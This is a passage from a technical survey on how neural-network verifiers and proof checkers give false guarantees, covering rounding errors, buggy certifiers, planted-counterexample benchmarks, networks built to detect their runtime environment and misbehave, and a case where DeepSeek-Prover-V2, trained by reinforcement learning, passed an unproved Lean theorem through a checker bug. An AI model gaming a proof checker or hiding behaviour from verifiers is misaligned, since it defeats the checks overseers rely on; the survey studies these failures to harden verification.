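The most damaging flaw was in the power iteration. After each round, the code tries to rescale the vector to length 1 by dividing it by its length plus 10⁻⁹, a term added to avoid dividing by zero. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, one round shrinks the vector to a length of 10⁻¹⁰, and dividing by 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ restores it only to about 0.09. The vector keeps shrinking over the following rounds, and the code computed a norm of 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, 6% too low.

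The shortfall can be very large on a real network. Tobler and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved all the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled all those in the last. Halving a ReLU unit's input halves its output, and the doubled weights compensate, so the network's true sensitivity hardly changes. But the small weights made the code's estimate of L fall sharply. The code certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at ε = 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

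The reported figure should arouse suspicion, because an MNIST network that Tobler and colleagues trained for robustness reached 95.40% under a sound certifier, and only at ε = 0.3.

Ties caused the second flaw. When the code computes the score of the extra class, it should leave out only the predicted class, but it leaves out every class whose score equals the highest one. If all the scores are equal, no class remains, the extra class gets a score of minus infinity, and the certifier accepts the input at any ε. The certificate is false because a tied input lies on the boundary between two predictions, where the smallest change can alter the answer. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to search for inputs on which all scores are zero, and confirmed the false certificates on models for three image datasets.

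The third flaw comes from floating-point arithmetic. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the smallest normal number in single precision, the code computed L = 0. It then certified every output at every radius.

The search for tied scores worked on fixed networks, whereas the other two flaws require an adversary to choose the weights. Training may not correct those weights. Tobler and colleagues put the toy network through 100 passes of Leino's robust training, using two examples they had chosen to keep its weights from changing. The weights did not move, because the gradients were too small to register. Someone who controls the starting weights and the data can therefore leave a false certificate in place after robust training, but these conditions are far from those of an ordinary training run.

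### A certifier with bounds from above

Tobler and colleagues replaced the power iteration with Gram iteration, which approaches the operator norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries), which is never smaller than the operator norm. Each round replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, its transpose times itself, which squares the operator norm. After n rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm of the result and takes the square root n times.

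For diag(2, 1), the bound before the first round is √5, about 2.24. One round gives diag(4, 1), whose Frobenius norm is √17, and the new bound is the square root of that, about 2.03. After two rounds the bound is 2.001. Squaring makes the largest entry dominate, so the bound tightens quickly. If the program stops early, L is too large and the certified radius is too small.

The certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs that a program meets its specification. The specification requires that if the certifier accepts an output, then for any input that produces that output, every input within ε gets the same prediction. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. To stop these from growing too long, it cuts them to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with an ancient method whose estimates are always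 slightly too high, which for √2 gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and so on.

The Dafny proof still takes a few standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. Its specification covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, running in exact arithmetic. The proof therefore does not account for rounding in the running network, which is the gap that Murray exploited.

### Whether training lowers the estimate below the truth

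Tobler and colleagues also trained three networks with Leino's method, without interfering with the weights, and compared the two certifiers on them. The table gives the share of test images that each certifier accepts.

| Dataset | ε | Estimate from below | Proven bound from above | Time to compute the proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.76% | 95.74% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.70% | 83.65% | 20 minutes |
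| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.42% | 46.12% | 19 hours |

Each test set has 10,000 images, so the certifiers' results differ on about 2, 5 and 30 images for the three networks. Every certificate based on the proven bound is correct, at least for the idealised network, so only the estimate-based certificates for those images can be false. Some of these may also be true, because the product of the layers' norms is only an upper limit on the network's sensitivity.

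This result is reassuring about these networks, and it comes from ordinary training, a rare source of evidence in this field. But Tobler and colleagues compared the certifiers only once, after training had finished, so they did not measure whether training drives the estimate below the true value. Measuring that would require recording the estimate and a sound bound at intervals during training, both for these networks and for networks trained without the estimate in the loss.

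Training that lowers the estimate weakens the directions that the power iteration has found, so a direction it has missed could grow unpenalised. This effect seems limited, because the more strongly a matrix stretches one direction, the faster the vector turns toward it. For the matrix diag(r, 1) with any r ≥ 1, starting at (0.01, 1) and multiplying ten times gives an estimate at most about 26% too low. The shortfall can be larger with fewer multiplications or a worse starting vector, and even moderate shortfalls add up across many layers.

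Tobler and colleagues conclude that Leino's implementation is good enough for training, provided that a verified certifier issues the certificates afterwards. SABR also uses one method for training and a separate one for certification.

### Networks with hidden counterexamples

Most verifiers have no proven alternative to be compared with, and nobody knows the right answers to hard problems. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed competition problems about small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. No participating tool found a violation in any of them, and Marabou reported that it had proved them all. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) recounts that Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

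Zhou and colleagues built a test for such cases by training networks that they knew to be wrong at chosen points. For each problem, they take a random input x with a label and pick a counterexample near the edge of the permitted region around x. The training loss has two parts. The first is

max(0, score of the correct class − score of the wrong class + 0.01),

calculated at the counterexample. It falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training has no reason to make the violation more conspicuous. The second part is adversarial training on the rest of the region, which removes violations that an attack could find.

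The two parts conflict. When Zhou and colleagues trained on only the latest attack at each step, the network kept becoming vulnerable again to earlier ones, so they trained on the attacks from the last 300 passes together. They then discarded every problem whose counterexample a much stronger set of attacks could still find. In the two networks they measured, the remaining counterexamples lay on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 from the nearest correctly classified input, while the permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. A network can therefore contain a known violation that thousands of attack steps from a thousand starting points fail to find.

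The benchmark has 26 networks and 206 problems with hidden counterexamples, so any claim to have proved one of those 206 is false. It also includes problems with no planted violation, so that developers cannot reject everything. Four verifiers had 100 seconds per problem.

| Verifier | Networks with false proofs | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 10 of 20 |
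| Marabou, 2023 version | One tanh network | 10 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformers | 19 of 20 |

The counts for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT are for runs that split cases on the state of individual units. When the tools split the input region instead, α,β-CROWN gave 7 false proofs and NeuralSAT gave 4. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave none, but neither could handle the transformers.

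The fault in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT was in the code for average pooling, which slides a window over an image and outputs the mean of the values inside it. This operation is linear, so it needs no relaxation. The width of the window and the distance it moves each time are separate settings, but the code was correct only when they were equal. When they differed, it computed wrong bounds without warning. Both verifiers had taken this code from the library auto_LiRPA, so their agreement was not independent evidence. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect that the fault in their verifier involves its interaction with the optimiser Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

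None of the tools gave a false proof on the 137 counterexamples in plain ReLU networks. This is weaker evidence of soundness than it appears, because a tool that times out cannot return a false proof. The tools also often failed to prove anything on the problems without a planted violation.

Zhou and colleagues trained these networks to hide violations from attacks, without using a verifier in the training. The false proofs therefore don't show that training leads networks to exploit a verifier's errors. However, some of the errors they revealed don't depend on unusual weights. The pooling bug depended on a setting of the pooling layer, so an engineer who trained an ordinary network with that setting against these bounds would have optimised the wrong formula from the first step.

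### Penalties in the competition

The annual competition's scoring discourages unsound answers. In 2025 and 2026, a correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect answer lost 150, and a time-out scored zero. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both describe this scale. If every error were detected, answering would raise a tool's expected score only when the answer had more than a 93.75% chance of being correct.

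But a false proof that nobody refutes earns 10 points. If q is the probability that a proof is false and d the probability that someone refutes a false one, the expected score is

10 − 160·q·d.

With d = 0.1, claiming a proof gains points on average even when the claim is 60% likely to be false. The choice of problems therefore matters as much as the size of the penalty. In the 2026 set based on CIFAR-100, tools found violations in 33 of the 200 problems, so a program that always claimed a proof would have scored −3,280 points. On 200 problems for which nobody could find a counterexample, like those in the 2023 transformer set, the same program would have earned the full 2,000 points.

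A penalty also has little effect outside the set of problems where it occurs, because a negative total for a set counts as zero. SobolBox lost 300 points for two incorrect answers on a set about image generators, which left it with −110 points there, and the organisers scored this as zero. It found 10 violations in that set and other tools found 12, so its two incorrect answers were probably false proofs.

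Like power iteration, SobolBox can underestimate the extreme it is looking for. It searches for the most extreme outputs it can reach and claims a proof if none of them violates the property. Its developer describes these proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". Still, none of the 115 proofs it claimed on the ACAS Xu problems turned out to be wrong. The best tools settled all 186 of these problems, so SobolBox's answers could be checked against theirs. Two other entrants, NNV and n2v, include a statistical method whose guarantees hold only with some probability.

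The competition's totals don't show how many proofs were unsound, because they combine incorrect results with those that lacked a valid counterexample. For the main track in 2026, Ladner and colleagues list 1,135 such results, compared with 62 in 2025 under the strict rule. Of these, 955 came from a new tool, Agate, whose developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. Those are unsupported claims of a violation rather than false proofs. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58, and five other tools had 28 between them, including one from α,β-CROWN, which produced 1,982 proofs. Vibecheck, built in two months with an AI coding assistant, finished second with 1,947 proofs and no listed errors.

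Two sets of problems in 2026 were designed so that at least some answers were known in advance. One was a new version of SoundnessBench. The other encodes 100 logical formulas as ReLU networks. Fifty of the formulas can be satisfied by some assignment of true and false values, and the other 50 cannot. A tool that claims a proof for one of the satisfiable formulas is certainly wrong. The organisers still used counterexamples to decide disagreements here too, but they suggest exploring the use of known answers to score future competitions.

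## When the deployed network is not the verified one, 2022 to 2026

Exact arithmetic protects a proof from rounding errors in the verifier, but the network still rounds every time it runs. Zombori and colleagues exploited errors in the verifier's calculations. From 2022, researchers increasingly studied the classifier, asking whether a correct proof about the idealised network also holds for the deployed one.

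### Rounding in certified radii and in random noise

Some certifiers compute the largest safe radius instead of checking a given one. A linear classifier predicts one class if w·x + b is positive and the other if it is negative. The distance from x to the boundary between the classes is

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. In exact arithmetic, no perturbation shorter than R changes the answer. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, computed R in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, moved x that far toward the boundary, and tried the neighbouring floating-point numbers. On random linear classifiers, they changed the answer within the computed radius in about half of the trials. The rate levels off there because rounding overestimates R about half the time. When they replaced the computed length of each perturbation with a proven upper limit on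 it, the success rate fell to about 5%.

They repaired the certifier by computing R with intervals that round outward and reporting the lower end, which reduced the success rate to zero. Subtracting a small constant from R would not be enough, because the rounding error in R reached the order of 1,000 on one classifier they built.

Jin and colleagues also attacked a small MNIST network trained in the ordinary way, without altering its weights or the test images. They found an adversarial example for each of 9,671 images, then ran a mixed-integer verifier on each image with the radius set to exactly that example's computed distance. The verifier falsely certified 1,531 of the images, though only at radii that the attackers chose to fall on the boundary.

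Rounding can do more damage in randomised smoothing, a method that scales to networks too large for most other certifiers. A smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs an ordinary classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. With two classes, if the winning class has probability p, no perturbation shorter than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

changes the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and a standard normal variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. The certifier estimates p from the samples, so it allows a small chance of error, typically one in a thousand.

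The proof works because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap so much that no classifier can treat them very differently. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding leaves traces that separate them. Their simplest classifier takes one number z and returns 1 if

(z − a) + a = z,

with a = 210/255. In exact arithmetic this always holds. In floating-point arithmetic it holds for practically every z that came from adding noise to a, but for only 46% of those that came from adding noise to 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the certifier guaranteed the answer at a within a radius of 1.26, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at 0, which is only 0.82 away. A larger version of the trick earned certificates of radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each of which had an adversarial example within distance 1.

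Voráček and Hein repair the method by rounding the noisy image to whole brightness levels and drawing those levels directly from exact random integers, which avoids floating-point addition. The radius in the example falls to 0.6, which is correct. If the certifier reuses the noise across images, certifying an image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82. On trained CIFAR-10 networks, the shares of 500 images certified by the old and new procedures never differed by more than 0.4 percentage points. The false certificates came from classifiers designed to produce them.

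Jin and colleagues report attacks on smoothed MNIST networks with success rates of up to 21.11% using only 100 noisy copies per image. With 10,000 copies, the rate at the same noise level was 4.79%. Jin and colleagues did not separate rounding errors from the sampling errors that the method permits, so these rates are weak evidence of the effect of rounding.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

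In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if every property it accepts holds for the idealised network, and practically sound if every property it accepts holds for the deployed network. Practical soundness depends on the environment, which includes the number format, the hardware, the software library and the order of additions. Parallel hardware may add the same terms in a different order on each run, so a single input can have several possible outputs, and the property must hold for all of them.

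Many verifiers round every interval outward to make their bounds theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues show that this doesn't guarantee practical soundness. Let ω = 2⁵³. In double precision, the next number after ω is ω + 2, and ω + 1 rounds back to ω. Suppose a verifier adds 1, 1 and ω in that order. It gets 2 and then ω + 2. Both results are exact, so outward rounding doesn't widen the interval, which contains only the true sum, ω + 2. A network that adds the same numbers starting from ω rounds back to ω after each 1, so its output is ω, which lies outside the interval.

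If the verifier adds the terms in the same order as the network, its interval always contains the network's result, so a known, fixed order is enough for practical soundness. If the order can vary, the verifier must use the order that gives the lowest result, and simple rules don't find it. For example, adding ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25 from largest to smallest gives ω + 6, while adding them from smallest to largest gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general, because a very similar problem is.

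More refined methods have the same weakness. DeepPoly and CROWN carry formulas instead of intervals through the network, but the verifier must still evaluate each formula in some order. DeepZ, part of the ERAN toolkit, also widens its intervals to allow for rounding in the network. The widening covers every order of adding ω and two 1s, but not every order of adding ω and nine 1s.

### Networks that detect where they run

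A network can use these differences to recognise its environment. Szász and colleagues built a neuron whose inputs always equal 1 and whose weights and bias make it compute

ω + 1 − ω.

With ω = 2²⁴, the result is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. They attached this neuron to the MNIST classifier that Zombori and colleagues had used, together with a similar switch that shifts every answer by one digit. The switch depends only on the environment. They made one version that shifts the answers in single precision and another that shifts them in double precision. Each classified 98.11% of test images correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other.

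Three more networks detect the order of additions. All of them behave normally when the computer adds the neuron's terms from left to right.

- **Order1** adds four copies of ω/4, then 1, then four copies of −ω/4, and repeats this 15 times. From left to right, every 1 disappears and the sum is 0. Many other orders preserve some of the 1s and trip the switch.
- **Order2** adds 512 copies of 2/512, then ω, then −ω. From left to right the sum is 2. If ω comes early enough, the small terms disappear and the sum is 0, which trips the switch.
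- **Order3** replaces the small terms with 512 copies of 1, so the left-to-right sum is 512. Very few orders reduce it to 0.

Calculating from left to right with outward rounding reveals Order1, because the first lost 1 already widens the interval. For Order2, the same calculation gives exactly 2 and misses the backdoor, although any other order of the weights would reveal it. For Order3, the interval contains 0 only if ω comes first or second.

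Szász and colleagues ran these networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, a CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Order1 malfunctioned in five of the eight. With PyTorch on the GPU, changing the batch size from one to ten raised its accuracy from 0.11% to 98.11%. Order2 malfunctioned only with the Flux library on the GPU with single images, and Order3 never did.

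They then ran ten verifier set-ups on the networks, using the first 100 MNIST test images and ε = 0.1. A set-up counted as catching a backdoor if it failed to certify any image.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order1 | Order2 | Order3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| β-CROWN (three set-ups), GCP-CROWN | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly, RefineZono | missed | caught | caught | missed |

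When a set-up missed a backdoor, it generally certified as many images as on the original network, between 94 and 97.

Some of the successes in the table had little to do with the verifiers' methods. The software for MIPVerify and MN-BaB happened to add the terms in an order that triggered Order1, so the network already misclassified the unperturbed images. Szász and colleagues attribute the detections of Order2 to wider intervals and perhaps a lucky order of additions, since none of these methods guarantees practical soundness. DeepPoly and DeepZ explicitly account for floating-point errors, whereas β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN ignore them.

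The precision attack succeeds because the verifier runs in one format and the network in another. A certificate meant only for double precision gives the user no warning about single precision unless it names the format, and on this network almost every answer in the wrong format is false. For Order3, no tested environment produced a wrong answer, so the experiment shows only that the verifiers would miss one if it occurred. Szász and colleagues argue that the verifiers should still reject the network, because it is very hard to list every order that a complex environment might use.

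An adversary chose the weights in all five networks. Szász and colleagues call the backdoors "quite obvious to detect" because they need very large weights, though spreading those weights over several layers could hide them. The results prove that a deployed network can behave completely differently from its idealised version, but they don't show how often training produces such a network.

### What rounding does to naturally trained networks

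Murray studied that question for the Lipschitz check, which compares the score difference at x with L·ε. The certifier he attacked makes no rounding errors itself, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

Murray first searched for pairs of inputs that a network classified differently, even though they were so close together that the certifier guaranteed the same answer for both. He started from a test image, used a standard attack to cross the boundary between two classes, and then repeatedly halved the distance back toward the image. He stopped after finding 30 pairs for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. The radii vary with the precision of the number format.

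| Format | Radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| Half precision | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| Single precision | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Double precision | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The check has to fail at small enough radii because it assumes that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. A rounded output changes in jumps whose size does not depend on how close the two inputs are. However large L is, L·ε is smaller than one jump when ε is small enough.

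His second search found no false certificate on the three trained networks. It used unaltered test images at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, and required the perturbed image to have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. For rounding errors to make a certificate false at these radii, they would have to overcome both the amount by which the image passed the check and the amount by which L overestimates the network's sensitivity. For most images, the rounding errors in these networks are far too small to do this.

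Murray then added huge biases that cancelled each other out, which increased the effect of rounding on the outputs about a millionfold. On the altered networks, the search refuted 24 of the certificates issued for MNIST (0.25%), 204 for Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

Since L does not depend on the biases, a training loss built from L contains almost no information about the rounding errors that large biases cause. Gradient descent is therefore unlikely to push a network toward this soundness gap, as it might with a bug that raises the computed bound directly. But the robustness part of the loss also wouldn't stop a network from drifting into the gap for some other reason. Murray's three original networks had no biases, so they can't be used to test this.

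### Adding the rounding error to the check

Murray's repair requires the score difference at x to exceed L·ε by a further rounding allowance D. To see where D comes from, write m̂ for the score difference that the deployed network computes and m for its exact value. At any x′ in the region,

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₁,
m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε,
m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E₂.

E₁ is the largest effect of rounding anywhere in the region and E₂ its largest effect at x. The middle line is the usual Lipschitz argument, which is valid only in exact arithmetic. The other two lines convert between the exact and rounded results, so the check has to allow for rounding twice. Combining them shows that the deployed network keeps its answer throughout the region if

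m̂(x) > L·ε + E₁ + E₂.

To calculate E₁ and E₂, the certifier goes through the network one layer at a time. A standard result in numerical analysis says that rounding changes a sum of n products by at most γₙ times the sum of their absolute values, where

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

and u is the unit roundoff, apart from a minute extra term for numbers close to zero. For small values of nu, γₙ is approximately nu. The total deviation after a layer is then at most

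α × (deviation before the layer) + β,

where α is roughly the most that the layer can stretch a vector, and β is the layer's own rounding error. β grows with the number of inputs to the layer and with the size of the values it receives. The certifier also has to prove that no intermediate result exceeds the largest number the format can hold, since the rounding formula fails if one does.

For example, the last hidden layer of the biased MNIST network has 128 units, and adding a million to each produces a vector of length about 11 million. With n = 128 in single precision, γₙ is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying γₙ by the vector's length gives about 86, and multiplying that by the size of the output weights gives the approximate error allowance at the output. The certifier accepts no image on this network or the other two biased ones, and rejects all the false certificates from the first search.

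The formula for γₙ holds for every order of additions, so it avoids the search for a worst order, which Szász and colleagues consider very hard. For the sum of ω, 1 and 1 in double precision, γ₃ is about 3 × 2⁻⁵³, and the formula allows an error of about 3 around the exact value ω + 2. That range includes ω, the result that the interval missed. For the precision detector running in single precision, the allowed error is about 6, which covers both 0 and 1, so a certifier that used this bound could not rule out the backdoor.

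Murray also speeds up the Gram iteration that computes an upper bound on each layer's norm. He runs it in double precision instead of exact fractions and adds a proven allowance for rounding error. For the CIFAR-10 network, this takes 19.5 seconds instead of many hours and gives almost identical bounds. Certifying an image then takes a few milliseconds.

### The cost in certified accuracy

The rounding allowance can be much larger than the actual error because it assumes the worst at every layer. Before deployment, an engineer can tighten it by also running the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs, plus a tiny allowance for the double-precision run, bounds the deviation at x. The certifier can also replace its worst-case estimates of the values in each layer with the sizes measured in the double-precision run, plus an allowance for input changes of up to ε. Murray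 proves that the certificates remain valid with these measurements.

The table gives the percentage of test examples that each method both classifies correctly and certifies. HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The ERAN columns give results for ERAN's GPU version of DeepPoly.

| Dataset | Murray, exact arithmetic | Murray, single precision | Murray, single precision with measurements | ERAN, exact arithmetic | ERAN, single precision |
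|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| HIGGS | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 | not tested | not tested |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most certificates because its inputs have a large norm relative to ε. Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, while the allowance that the check already makes for perturbations grows with ε. The norm is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10 and about 35 times ε on the 62-class EMNIST set. Network size doesn't explain the difference, since the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses less than one percentage point. Width does affect the loss on HIGGS, where widening the hidden layers from 128 to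 1,024 units raised it from 0.42 to 5.93 points, though measurements kept it to 1.4 points or less.

These results also support a stronger conclusion about the three original networks than a failed search could. The new check accepts only images that the old one also accepts, so if an image passes the new check, its old certificate also holds for the deployed network. Including misclassified images, the new check confirms 9,565 of the 9,574 certificates on MNIST, 8,298 of the 8,365 on Fashion MNIST, and 3,295 of the 4,612 on CIFAR-10, where it leaves 1,317 undecided. Ordinary training against a Lipschitz bound therefore produced at most 9 certificates on MNIST and 67 on Fashion MNIST that rounding could invalidate, and possibly none.

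### How fair the comparison with ERAN is

Because ERAN's single-precision mode certifies so little, Murray used a more lenient configuration for the table, in which ERAN analyses the network in double precision and allows for only some of the network's single-precision rounding. These ERAN figures are therefore not fully sound. Even so, ERAN kept only 7.3% of its exact-arithmetic result on CIFAR-10 and 1.3% on the 47-class EMNIST set, while Murray's certifier with measurements kept 76.6% and 98.3%. ERAN adds a rounding allowance to each product in its analysis, and these accumulate with the network's depth and width, whereas Murray's certifier adds a single allowance to the final score difference. In double precision, neither tool loses any certificates.

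ERAN proves robustness to changes limited at each pixel, while Murray's method proves it for changes limited in overall length. Murray converted the radii so that ERAN's region lies inside his own, which makes ERAN's task easier. But all five networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, and networks trained for one certifier are often hard for another to certify. The absolute scores therefore favour Murray's method. The loss from rounding is a better comparison, because it measures each tool against its own result in exact arithmetic. Even so, a network trained for ERAN might also lose less.

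Murray's certifier has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while ERAN took 92 to 547 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. Murray's certifier must also compute the layer bounds once for each image network, which takes up to a minute and a half.

### What remains unproved

Murray checked his theorems with Rocq, a proof assistant that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The proofs assume some standard properties of matrix norms without proving them. He wrote the proofs with AI tools and audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements himself.

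The certifier that produced the results is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof connects it to the theorems. Murray tested the part that works in exact arithmetic against the formally verified certifier, and their outputs matched on the three original networks. He audited the new floating-point parts by hand. A bug in those parts could still produce a false certificate, as the pooling error in auto_LiRPA did.

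The theorems also assume that each operation follows the standard rounding rules. Murray found that TensorFlow, which he used to train some of the networks, breaks these rules in single precision by replacing extremely small results with zero, and it has no supported way to turn this off. He therefore ran the networks in a simple NumPy program that performs one operation at a time. He also worked out how much to increase the error allowance for software that behaves like TensorFlow. The increase is tiny in single precision, but the Rocq proof does not cover this extension. The proof also covers only one fixed order of additions, although the textbook formula holds for every order.

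The theory does not cover smooth activations such as tanh. It also leaves out batch normalisation and residual connections, and Murray expects that each of these two would need one more term. Fused operations, which combine several steps and round only once, need a separate rounding model, as do chip-specific routines.

### Fixing the environment or bounding its error

Szász and colleagues conclude that practically sound verifiers will have to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment. In the best case, the environment always performs the same operations in the same order and format, and the verifier follows them exactly. Its intervals can then stay narrow because they cover only one sequence of rounding errors, but the certificate holds only for that sequence. In the experiments with Order1, switching from single images to batches of ten reversed the network's behaviour. An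 engineer who relies on such a certificate therefore has to keep the library, hardware and batch size fixed, and many graphics-card programs do not guarantee a fixed order of operations at all.

Murray's approach requires less control over the environment. His bound depends on the number format and the rounding rules, and the mathematics behind it allows any order of additions. Because the bound allows for the worst case, it can reject networks that would work. For example, Order1 behaves normally in an environment that always adds from left to right, and a verifier that followed that order exactly could correctly accept it. Murray's kind of bound would reject it everywhere because of the network's huge cancelling weights. This is probably an advantage for a network from an untrusted source, since the recipient may not know where it will eventually run.

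Both approaches still depend on the number format. Murray's bound does not cover a single-precision network after someone converts it to half precision, and in half precision his certifier accepts no images on any of the networks. It does not attempt CIFAR-10, because the first layer adds 3,072 products, which makes nu 1.5, far too large for a useful bound. ERAN also certified nothing in half precision. Murray suggests modelling chips that multiply in half precision but add the products in single precision, which would make the error bound much smaller. Such a certificate would hold only on hardware that adds this way, so part of the environment would again have to be fixed.

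## AI-written proofs and the proof checkers they fooled, 2025 to 2026

Murray could let AI tools write his proofs because Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checked every step. A person or program writes definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and the proof assistant checks whether each proof is valid. This division of work made proof assistants seem the safest verifiers to train against.

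A Lean user normally writes a proof as a series of tactics, commands such as "simplify this expression" or "consider two cases". Lean's front end runs these commands and assembles a proof term, a complete derivation in a small formal language. In this language, every statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. A separate part of Lean, the proof kernel, computes the proof term's type by fixed rules and accepts the theorem only if that type matches the statement.

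It therefore doesn't matter how anyone found the proof, even if a tactic had bugs or a language model guessed, because the kernel should reject any invalid derivation. The kernel works with exact symbols, so its checks need no tolerances, and it provides no gradient for training.

Unlike a network verifier, a kernel cannot be slightly wrong, because every statement follows from a single contradiction. If a kernel accepts one proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that has no proof, it can be made to accept a proof of any statement. People who test kernels therefore look for proofs of False.

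A correct kernel also doesn't help if it is given the wrong theorem. In *A better Lean checker*, Rute (2025) gives the example of a file that redefines the plus sign to mean multiplication. The kernel correctly accepts a proof that 1 × 0 = 0, but Lean prints the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0, which misleads anyone who reads it.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

In spring 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model that writes Lean proofs. DeepSeek had trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when Lean accepted an attempted proof. By early May, members of the Lean community were discussing one of the model's published solutions, which was not a valid proof.

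The problem came from miniF2F, a collection of mathematics problems for testing provers. The task was to prove the true statement that if n non-negative numbers have a product of 1, their sum is at least n. At one step, the model used the tactic "apply?", which searches Lean's library for facts that might help and suggests them. It had not proved the step, so Lean should have reported the proof as incomplete. Because of a bug, Lean instead left the theorem out of its record of proved results and never sent it to the kernel, so the kernel could not reject it.

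Some people suggested that DeepSeek should have used lean4checker, a tool that reruns the kernel on everything in a compiled file. Rute points out that this would not have been enough, because lean4checker did not check whether the file contained the theorem.

The step the model skipped was false as written. It was meant to be the rule that the average of m non-negative numbers is at least the m-th root of their product. GasStationManager (2025) started a second discussion, *A more robust RL pipeline*, in which Thomas Zhu noticed that the exponent 1/m used whole-number division, which rounds down. For m = 2 the exponent becomes 0, and any positive number to the power 0 is 1, so the step becomes the claim that the average of two positive numbers is at least 1, which is false for 0.1 and 0.1. No sound checker could have accepted a proof of this step, although the final theorem is true.

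This evidence comes from ordinary training, since nobody had told the model to deceive Lean. Rute thinks a model can find such a bug by trying millions of things at random, and that training then teaches it to repeat whatever worked. GasStationManager, who developed the proof-checking tool SafeVerify, thought DeepSeek's model had probably learned to reuse the trick. But Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent kernel nanoda, said it was unclear whether the fault had affected training or only the reported results. To find out, someone would have to count the false proofs at successive stages of training, but no one in the discussion had such a count.

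The case also changed what people considered dangerous, because DeepSeek's model had used an everyday tactic to keep a theorem from reaching the kernel. According to Rute, people had believed that only a metaprogram could do this. Metaprograms are code in a Lean file that runs while Lean processes the file and can change how Lean interprets the rest of it.

### Proposals for sturdier training

GasStationManager argued that reinforcement learning encourages models to break the proof checker without reporting it. One proposal was to add canaries to the training problems, where a canary is either a statement known to be false or a pair made up of a statement and its negation. If the checker accepts a proof of a false statement, or proofs of both statements in a pair, it must be faulty.

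Canaries have two weaknesses. Engineers who discard every model that proves a canary may be left with models whose exploits work only on other problems. Rute added that a language model might not attempt a blatantly false statement, so a canary would have to be less obviously false.

GasStationManager also proposed having a second language model read each proof without access to Lean, and tried this with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both models flagged that "apply?" did not prove the step. They also rejected another of DeepSeek's solutions, which had passed the proof checkers, because they could not follow its tactics. A reward based on their verdicts would have penalized the model for a valid proof.

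When GasStationManager asked them to judge only whether each intermediate claim was true, they approved the outlines of both proofs, including the inequality that is false as written. They had recognised a familiar theorem and missed the whole-number division that makes this version false.

Rute was more optimistic about the checkers. He proposed a fast checker for the training loop and a more rigorous one for periodic tests and all published results. Bailey agreed that re-checking everything during training would be too slow. Rute expected good standards to end most of these problems, unless someone found "a true bug in the actual kernel" or something equally elaborate. In December 2025, he still described cases of AI exploiting Lean's quirks as rare (Rute, 2025).

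### A reward for the wrong property

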